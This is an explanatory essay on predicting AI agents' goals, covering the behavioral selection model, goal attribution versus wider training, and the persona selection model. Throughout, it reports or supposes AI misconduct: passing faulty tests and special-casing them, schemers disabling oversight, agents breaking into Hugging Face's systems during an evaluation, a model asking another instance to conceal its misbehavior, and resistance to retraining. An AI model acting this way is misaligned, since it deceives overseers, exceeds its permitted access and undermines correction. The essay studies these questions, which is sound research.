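The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to work out which motives could produce the behavior that training rewards. The model treats a trained AI as containing "cognitive patterns", roughly ways of choosing actions. Training strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward, so the patterns that still have influence after training should be the ones whose actions led to their own selection. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of the two researchers, explains the model further and describes three kinds of pattern that training would favor.

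Fitness-seekers are models whose goal is to be selected, or something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers have a different long-term goal and seek selection to gain the power to achieve it. Kludges have a mixture of narrower motives that happen to earn reward in training, such as a drive to flatter the user or to write the expected answer into the code when a test won't pass.

An agent that follows its instructions can do just as well, but only if the scoring is correct. Suppose training includes 1,000 tasks, and in 20 of them the tests pass only wrong results. An agent that always follows its instructions can earn full reward on the other 980. A fitness-seeker can earn it on all 1,000 by producing whatever passes the tests. So can a schemer that does the same, and so can a kludge that usually follows instructions but has a habit of special-casing tests it struggles to pass.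 Training will favor these three over the instruction-follower, but the rewards don't favor any one of the three over the others. If the developers fix the 20 tests, all four agents earn the same reward.

The motives matter because they lead to different behavior after training. A capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to get a high score, and a schemer might try to disable oversight. A kludge probably wouldn't pursue a very unfamiliar strategy competently, because its habits fit the tasks it was trained on. We would expect it to behave consistently across contexts within the range of its training, and much less consistently outside that range.

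The model doesn't estimate how likely each kind of pattern is. When several patterns earn equal reward, many other things could determine which one develops, including what the AI learned in pretraining. The follow-up also acknowledges that the original account leaves out how an AI's reflection on its motives affects them, and that this reflection might be their main cause.

### Evidence for ends that span runs

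Separate runs with different assignments would reveal a goal of the model's own if they all advanced it, especially when doing so lowered their scores. The runs wouldn't need shared memory, because they all use the same trained model and could each arrive at the same goal independently.

The evidence that models keep a goal of their own across contexts is much weaker than the evidence for score-seeking. Mazeika's group found preferences between outcomes that stay stable from one question to the next, but these are mostly stated choices. In the shutdown experiments, GPT-5 and o3 seemed to be trying to finish the assigned task rather than to survive.

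During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly concerned with how the evaluation scored them, though some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only a high score on its own run would have had little reason to take that risk, unless it already expected to fail. But the agents were all in the same evaluation, with the same scorer, so their cooperation doesn't show that they shared a goal that would have lasted beyond the evaluation.

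Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. These attempts reached beyond a single run, but the model may have been trying to protect the result of the run it was in.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported so much overt misbehavior. It reasoned that if the company can detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice systematic attempts to gain power, or a model that pretended to share its developers' aims during training. METR warned that this reasoning could stop working, because a future model that misbehaves much less may have better motives or may have learned to avoid detection.

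A clean record is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is Anthropic's assessment of its own model. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that in most existing work on models' personas, researchers describe how models behave in familiar situations and don't look for evidence that could distinguish between competing motives.

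Current agents may also not be stable enough to keep such a goal for long. The follow-up on the behavioral selection model says that they tend to become unstable in very long contexts, where their errors often accumulate. It expects this to change as agents gain better memory and communicate more with one another. It also expects their motives to keep changing after deployment. If so, pre-release tests on separate runs could miss a goal that agents develop only later.

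## Does greater consistency show goals or only wider training?

Suppose a newer refund agent can handle a missing test tool, a dead network and a misleading error message, and the older agent failed on all three. The improvement could come from the newer agent having a goal, or from training that included more problems like these.

### The argument for goals

Supposing that the system has a goal explains the three successes briefly and commits the forecaster to predictions about problems nobody has tried yet, such as a full disk or an expired password. Without a goal, the forecaster has to find matching training for each problem or assume it existed.

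Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, argues that this kind of consistency comes with the ability to do long tasks, a point he considers almost a tautology. Finishing a big engineering project means bringing about a particular result despite surprises, so anyone who can do it must be able to get past obstacles and return to the same course. By "wanting", Soares means only this pattern of behavior. We might say that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it threw out the oranges someone had put in it, fetched some apples and found a power socket.

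Critics replied that some long tasks, such as designing a complicated machine on paper, contain few surprises. They also pointed out that a language model could give good advice on getting past obstacles, and someone could connect that advice to tools, without the model having any goal beyond the one in its prompt. Soares's defenders count this as wanting too. If so, ability at long tasks may show that a system pursues a goal without showing that the goal persists beyond the prompt.

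*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists other reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI, then criticizes the larger argument they are part of. Goal-directed systems are likely to be economically valuable, and training may produce them even when developers don't intend it. Systems with some goal-directedness may also become more goal-directed over time, because choices that work against each other waste effort.

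Training also can't cover every situation. If 20 features of a machine can each be normal, missing or broken, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and a million training tasks would cover fewer than one in 3,000 of them. An agent that works out what each situation requires can handle the rest. Rewards based on outcomes favor such an agent because they depend on the result, however the agent achieves it.

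Some evidence suggests that coping with obstacles is a general ability. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability. Agents' scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Agents that had only learned many unrelated responses wouldn't obviously score so similarly on such different tasks. But the results are preliminary, and more capable models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlations may be evidence about capability more than about goals.

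### The argument for wider training

An obstacle that seems unusual to a tester may be familiar to the model from training. Suppose developers train a model on a million attempts at tasks that average 50 steps, and something unexpected goes wrong at 2% of steps. The model then meets a million unexpected problems. A type of problem that makes up only one in 10,000 of these would still come up about 100 times, giving the model a lot of practice at handling it.

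The agent could also handle all 3.5 billion combinations with 40 responses, one for each missing feature and one for each broken feature, as long as the fixes don't interfere with each other. Sometimes they will. For example, the fix for a missing test tool is to download it, which fails if the network is down. But there are only 760 ways for two of the 20 features to fail together, so a long training run could cover those as well.

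A learned response can be fairly general. For example, "when a command is missing, find out which package contains it" would work for thousands of commands. A system with a few hundred responses like this, each triggered by a certain kind of error, could look very much as if it had the goal of producing working software.

Wider training explains some of the evidence from real agents better than a stable goal does. Models recovered from tool faults much less often when retrying didn't help, and some Llama models had trouble stopping after an error they couldn't fix if the record described the failed call instead of containing it. An agent that pursued the goal itself should be less sensitive to these differences, although a weak agent might still fail because of them.

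### Why the two predictions converge

Now suppose that training rewarded the agent only for working code. The agent earned that reward by installing the test tool when it was missing, writing its own script when the network was down, and reading the project's notes when someone had renamed the command. Then the agent encounters a full disk, which never came up in training.

A forecaster who compares only the actions will find no match, because none of the rewarded actions frees disk space. But every training situation matches at a more abstract level, because in each one the agent earned reward by doing whatever would get the code working. A forecaster who expects the agent to do what earned reward in similar situations will then predict that it does whatever gets the code working, which is also what someone who attributes that goal to the agent would predict.

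As training becomes more varied, the rewarded actions have less in common apart from the goal they serve. If the model has learned that goal, the goal explanation and the wider-training explanation predict the same behavior. Their predictions still differ if the model has learned only the separate actions.

The two accounts also depend on each other. To choose the right goal, a forecaster who attributes goals needs to know what training rewarded. If some tests accepted only wrong results, the goal that fits all the rewards is passing the tests rather than writing working code. A forecaster who relies on similarity needs to decide which similarities matter, and the most useful standard may be whether the same action would serve the same goal.

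The two accounts can predict different behavior in situations where training was thin or rewarded different ends in different places, so the dispute isn't only about words. They also differ on what happens if developers change one response. If the agent has a separate fix for each problem, training it to stop downloading tools shouldn't affect how it handles a renamed command, but if a single goal produces both responses, changing that goal should affect both.

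### Is a goal just a summary of learned responses?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) defend a view they call goal reductionism. They argue that an AI learns many rules of thumb, each triggered by certain contexts, and that people may choose to describe these compactly as a goal. On this view, a goal is a way of categorizing behavior, whereas the opposing view, goal realism, holds that the goal comes first and explains the behavior.

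They associate goal realism with the idea that an AI has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery that achieves goals, so that the same machinery could serve a new goal swapped into the slot. They doubt that training would produce this, because keeping information that might be useful for some other goal takes resources, and specializing in the tasks at hand takes fewer. This argument seems weaker for today's agents. Developers train them on a wide range of assignments and users give them a new one each time, so taking on a new goal from the prompt is part of the task.

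Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system may not describe what the system does. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many possible operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the planner searches through more plans, it will find ones that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating, rather than cunning ways to avoid lawsuits.

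Their other example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly every small dark dot in its pond is a fly, so evolution would have favored a frog that aims at dots just as much as one that aims at flies. Fodor thought there must be a fact about which of these the frog aims at, and that natural selection couldn't explain it. A reductionist replies that the frog's goal is no more precise than its behavior. What matters in practice is that the system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet.

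That reply is reasonable for a frog that stays in its pond. But if someone throws in a black pellet, a forecaster who assumed the frog wants dots will predict its response correctly, while one who assumed it wants flies will not. So even if both goals are only summaries of the frog's behavior, "wants dots" is the better summary. The same is true of a coding agent that might be trying to write working code or trying to pass tests.

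A summary can also be useful without being complete. Suppose an agent has 200 learned responses, and 190 match what an agent seeking working code would do. The other ten include habits such as repeating a failed download. If all 200 responses come up equally often, a forecaster who assumes the agent has that goal will be right about 95% of the time, and can improve on that by remembering the ten exceptions. Neither the goal nor the list of exceptions tells the forecaster what the agent will do in a new situation. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that their view leaves open which learned patterns will most influence an agent in situations unlike training, and how those patterns will affect its behavior over the long term. These may be the most important questions for agents that work on long tasks.

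### What three new obstacles would show

When the two accounts make different predictions, Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the agent has the goal / chance of the result if it has only learned responses)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both accounts imply a 0.95 chance that the agent succeeds in a familiar situation. Each success then multiplies the odds of one account over the other by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so even a hundred successes leave the odds unchanged.

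Now the agent meets an obstacle unlike anything in its training. If it has the goal, its chance of getting past the obstacle is 0.8 rather than 1, because it may lack the skill. If it has only learned responses, the chance that one of them happens to work is 0.3. Three successes at three different new obstacles multiply the odds that the agent has the goal by (0.8/0.3)³, or about 19. Someone who began with even odds would then be 95% confident that it has the goal, and someone who began at 9 to 1 against would be at about 2 to 1 in favor.

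A failure multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.7, so it favors learned responses by 3.5 to 1. Two successes and one failure would leave the odds at only about 2 to 1 for the goal.

But suppose training did include similar obstacles. Learned responses would then give the agent a 0.8 chance too, and the shift would disappear. A tester who doesn't know whether training included them has to allow for both possibilities:

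| What the tester knows about the three obstacles | Chance of three successes with the goal | Chance with only learned responses | Shift toward the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training had nothing like them | 51% | 3% | 19 to 1 |
| 10% chance that training covered all three | 51% | 8% | 7 to 1 |
| 50% chance that training covered all three | 51% | 27% | 2 to 1 |
| Training covered all three | 51% | 51% | None |

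Even a 10% chance that training covered the whole set of obstacles removes most of the evidence that the agent has a goal. The agent's successes can then shift the odds toward a goal by at most a factor of 10, however many of the obstacles it gets past.

The limit is less strict if the obstacles come from unrelated sources, so that training might have covered one but not another. If each obstacle independently has a 50% chance of being familiar, three successes shift the odds by about 3 to 1, and more successes shift them further. Testing the same obstacle three times doesn't help in this way, because one learned response would explain all three successes.

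The numbers also apply only to a capable agent. If a weaker agent with the goal had only a 0.35 chance of getting past each obstacle, three successes would shift the odds by less than 2 to 1. Obstacles that are too hard for an agent therefore provide little evidence about its goals.

Outside testers can't fill in the first column of the table with much confidence, because developers rarely publish their training tasks. Public benchmarks are an especially poor source of new obstacles, since later models may have trained on them.

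### Predicting from a character

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model borrows from both accounts and offers another way to make predictions. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate the people and fictional characters whose words it reads, which Marks and colleagues call personas. Later training serves as evidence about one character, the Assistant. If developers reward a certain reply, the language model shifts weight toward versions of the Assistant that would have written it.

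A forecaster who uses this model infers from the training data what sort of character would give the rewarded replies, then uses that character's goals and traits to predict what it would do in a new situation. For example, Marks and colleagues say that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful questions, we can expect it to dislike being retrained to answer them, even if no training example covered this.

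Some of their evidence comes from surprising results of narrow training. Researchers who trained a model to use outdated names for birds found that it also said the United States had 38 states, as if it were the 19th century. Others trained a model on statements that an AI called Pangolin answers in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never shown it an example. In both cases, the new behavior differs from the training examples but fits the character they implied.

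Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly influenced whether narrow training made the model misbehave more widely. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. This suggests that the narrow training drew on a kind of character the model had already learned.

One commenter objected that the persona selection model could have explained the opposite results just as well. Training an AI to write insecure code makes it more malicious in general, which supposedly shows that it infers a malicious character. But most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If the training had only made the AI careless, that would have seemed to confirm the persona selection model too. The commenter wanted to see surprising predictions made in advance.

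One of the paper's authors replied that the examples were worse than ordinary carelessness. The author estimated that about a sixth of them added an unrequested command that lets anyone read, change or run a file. The author also pointed out that malicious behavior remained rare after the training, so the question was only whether it had become more common.

For example, suppose 1% of the characters a model could play are malicious, and a malicious character would write this kind of code half the time, compared with 5% for the others. After one example, the malicious share rises about ninefold, from 1% to 9%, although most of the characters are still well-meaning. The commenter accepted that the bird names were harder to explain away. Still, the general objection seems fair, because explaining a result by a character chosen afterwards is as unhelpful as explaining it by a goal chosen afterwards.

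### Preferences outside the Assistant's replies

Marks and colleagues also describe an experiment that is hard to explain in terms of a single character. They wrote a message in which a user proposes to flip a coin and asks Claude to work out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice if it lands on heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands on tails. They ended the message just before the result of the flip and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue writing the user's message.

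The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, including some where tails led to the good task, the model generally favored the result that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

This is a small sign of consistency across contexts, because developers train the Assistant's replies and not the user's messages. But the model had no real coin to influence, and the experiment didn't test whether it would find different ways to avoid the bad task. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The language model may have preferences of its own, it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may have carried over to other characters.

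The explanations differ on where goals come from. Marks and colleagues describe one extreme as the operating system view, in which the language model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters. At the other extreme, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant only for its own reasons. They also imagine an intermediate case, in which a simple mechanism switches between characters. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to change characters until one held the user's attention. The system would then keep users engaged by varied means, even though none of the characters had that goal. Marks and colleagues expect that the mechanism's "goal" would be easy to predict from the training, and that the mechanism might not work in situations very different from training.

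### Will more reinforcement learning wear the character away?

Marks and colleagues aren't sure that their persona selection model will remain accurate. They note that neural networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning without human games to imitate, so goal-directed behavior doesn't have to come from a human-like character. They expect current training to reuse characters from the pretraining data because that is an easy way to produce the behavior developers reward. But much longer training could teach an AI system behavior that has little to do with those characters. They say that training after pretraining grew substantially during 2025, and they expect it to keep growing. Their impression was that the persona selection model hadn't become less useful that year, but they didn't measure this.

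Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, thought this question was especially important. In a comment on the paper, he described what the scenario assumes will happen once developers spend more computation on training agents than on pretraining. The model first learns to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and then the agent training gradually distorts that character. It might come to think that a convenient turn of phrase doesn't count as dishonest, or that lying is acceptable when a task requires it. It might also start out gathering information and resources to help users, then come to seek them for their own sake.

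One of the paper's authors asked whether Kokotajlo meant that characters would explain less of the AI's behavior or that the Assistant would become a worse character, and whose goals these would be. Kokotajlo answered that they would be the Assistant's, but that the distinction between the Assistant and the language model would be breaking down by then. The author compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which all developed from the same structure but now look very different. Kokotajlo agreed that this was what he had in mind.

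So they disagreed less than it first seemed. Both could imagine an Assistant that descends from a human-like character but no longer resembles one. A forecaster would then learn less by asking what a helpful person would do and more by asking what the agent training had rewarded. The author also thought it was hard to test which picture is right, because a character and something alien could both seek power or game an evaluation.

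Other critics expect a sharper break. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) points out that reasoning models use procedures that have little to do with character, such as writing two different answers and choosing the better one. The character can still affect which answers come up and which one is chosen. The essay's main concern is superintelligent AI, because pretraining data contains no real examples of how a kind superintelligence behaves. A commenter replied that the motives a model has already learned should mostly persist as it becomes more capable. A defender of the essay's argument granted that Claude has kept a somewhat similar character despite its reinforcement learning, but still expected the differences from human learning to matter later.

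*How does reinforcement learning affect models* (2026) suggests that a little reinforcement learning may select among characters the model learned from its training text, but that after a lot of it, thinking of the model as a character is no longer useful. Its main evidence is that strong training pressure can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which wouldn't happen if the model were just becoming more like one of the people whose writing it was trained on. This is weak evidence about the model's goals, because an agent could reason in strange shorthand and still care about the same things.

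*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect. It gave models various personas and checked how much each persona changed their performance. Qwen3-32B, which had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, performed most steadily. Gemma 3, which had some of this training, was modestly steadier than Llama 3, which had none. The paper also found that such training made models less faithful to their assigned personas, including when solving the same math problems.

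This result fits both accounts. Someone who attributes goals to the models could say that they sought the right answer whichever character they were playing, while someone who relies on similarity could say that training had rewarded right answers regardless of character, so the models learned to give them in any character. The comparison also involves models from different developers, so the reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

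### Which account helps with which question?

Neither account has to win every time. A forecaster can choose between them according to what needs predicting.

| Question | More useful account | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome will the agent reach? | Goal attribution | The agent is capable, and training rewarded one end |
| Which exact steps will it take? | Data-similarity | The forecaster knows the training or has seen many runs |
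| What will it do in a familiar setting? | Either | Data-similarity also predicts habits and typical mistakes |
| What will it do in a new setting? | Goal attribution | The agent has the skill to find another way |
| Will it pursue today's assignment? | Goal attribution | The instructions are clear and the score agrees with them |
| What will it pursue across all assignments? | Neither reliably | What training rewarded everywhere is a starting point |

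For example, suppose an agent could confirm the refund fix in four equally good ways. A forecaster who knows only the agent's goal can predict that it will confirm the fix, but has a one in four chance of guessing the method. A forecaster who knows that the agent used one method in 70% of its rewarded attempts can guess the method correctly about 70% of the time. The small reasoning model that made detours for useless keys is a real example.

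Attributing goals to a system lets a forecaster make a prediction even when nothing in the training record resembles the new setting. But that prediction can easily be too optimistic. In the tests with simulated tools, a forecaster who assumed that a capable agent would find a way around a permanent fault would have been wrong more often than not. Knowing that most training errors clear on retry, if they do, would have helped predict those failures.

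Goals assigned in a prompt are easier to predict than lasting ones because the forecaster can read them, but they can also fade. *Persistent Personas?* (2026) found that models given a persona kept to it less and less over long conversations, especially when they also had a task to complete. Their replies became more like those of the same models without a persona. For long runs, a forecaster may therefore predict better by giving more weight to the model's default behavior from training.

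To predict which goals an AI system will keep across assignments, a forecaster can't rely on a prompt and has to look for what earned reward in almost all of its training tasks. Gathering information is a plausible candidate, since it helps with nearly any task. An agent that had come to value information for its own sake would usually seem thorough. To detect the difference, researchers would have to give it tasks where more information was available but useless, and see whether it gathered that information anyway.
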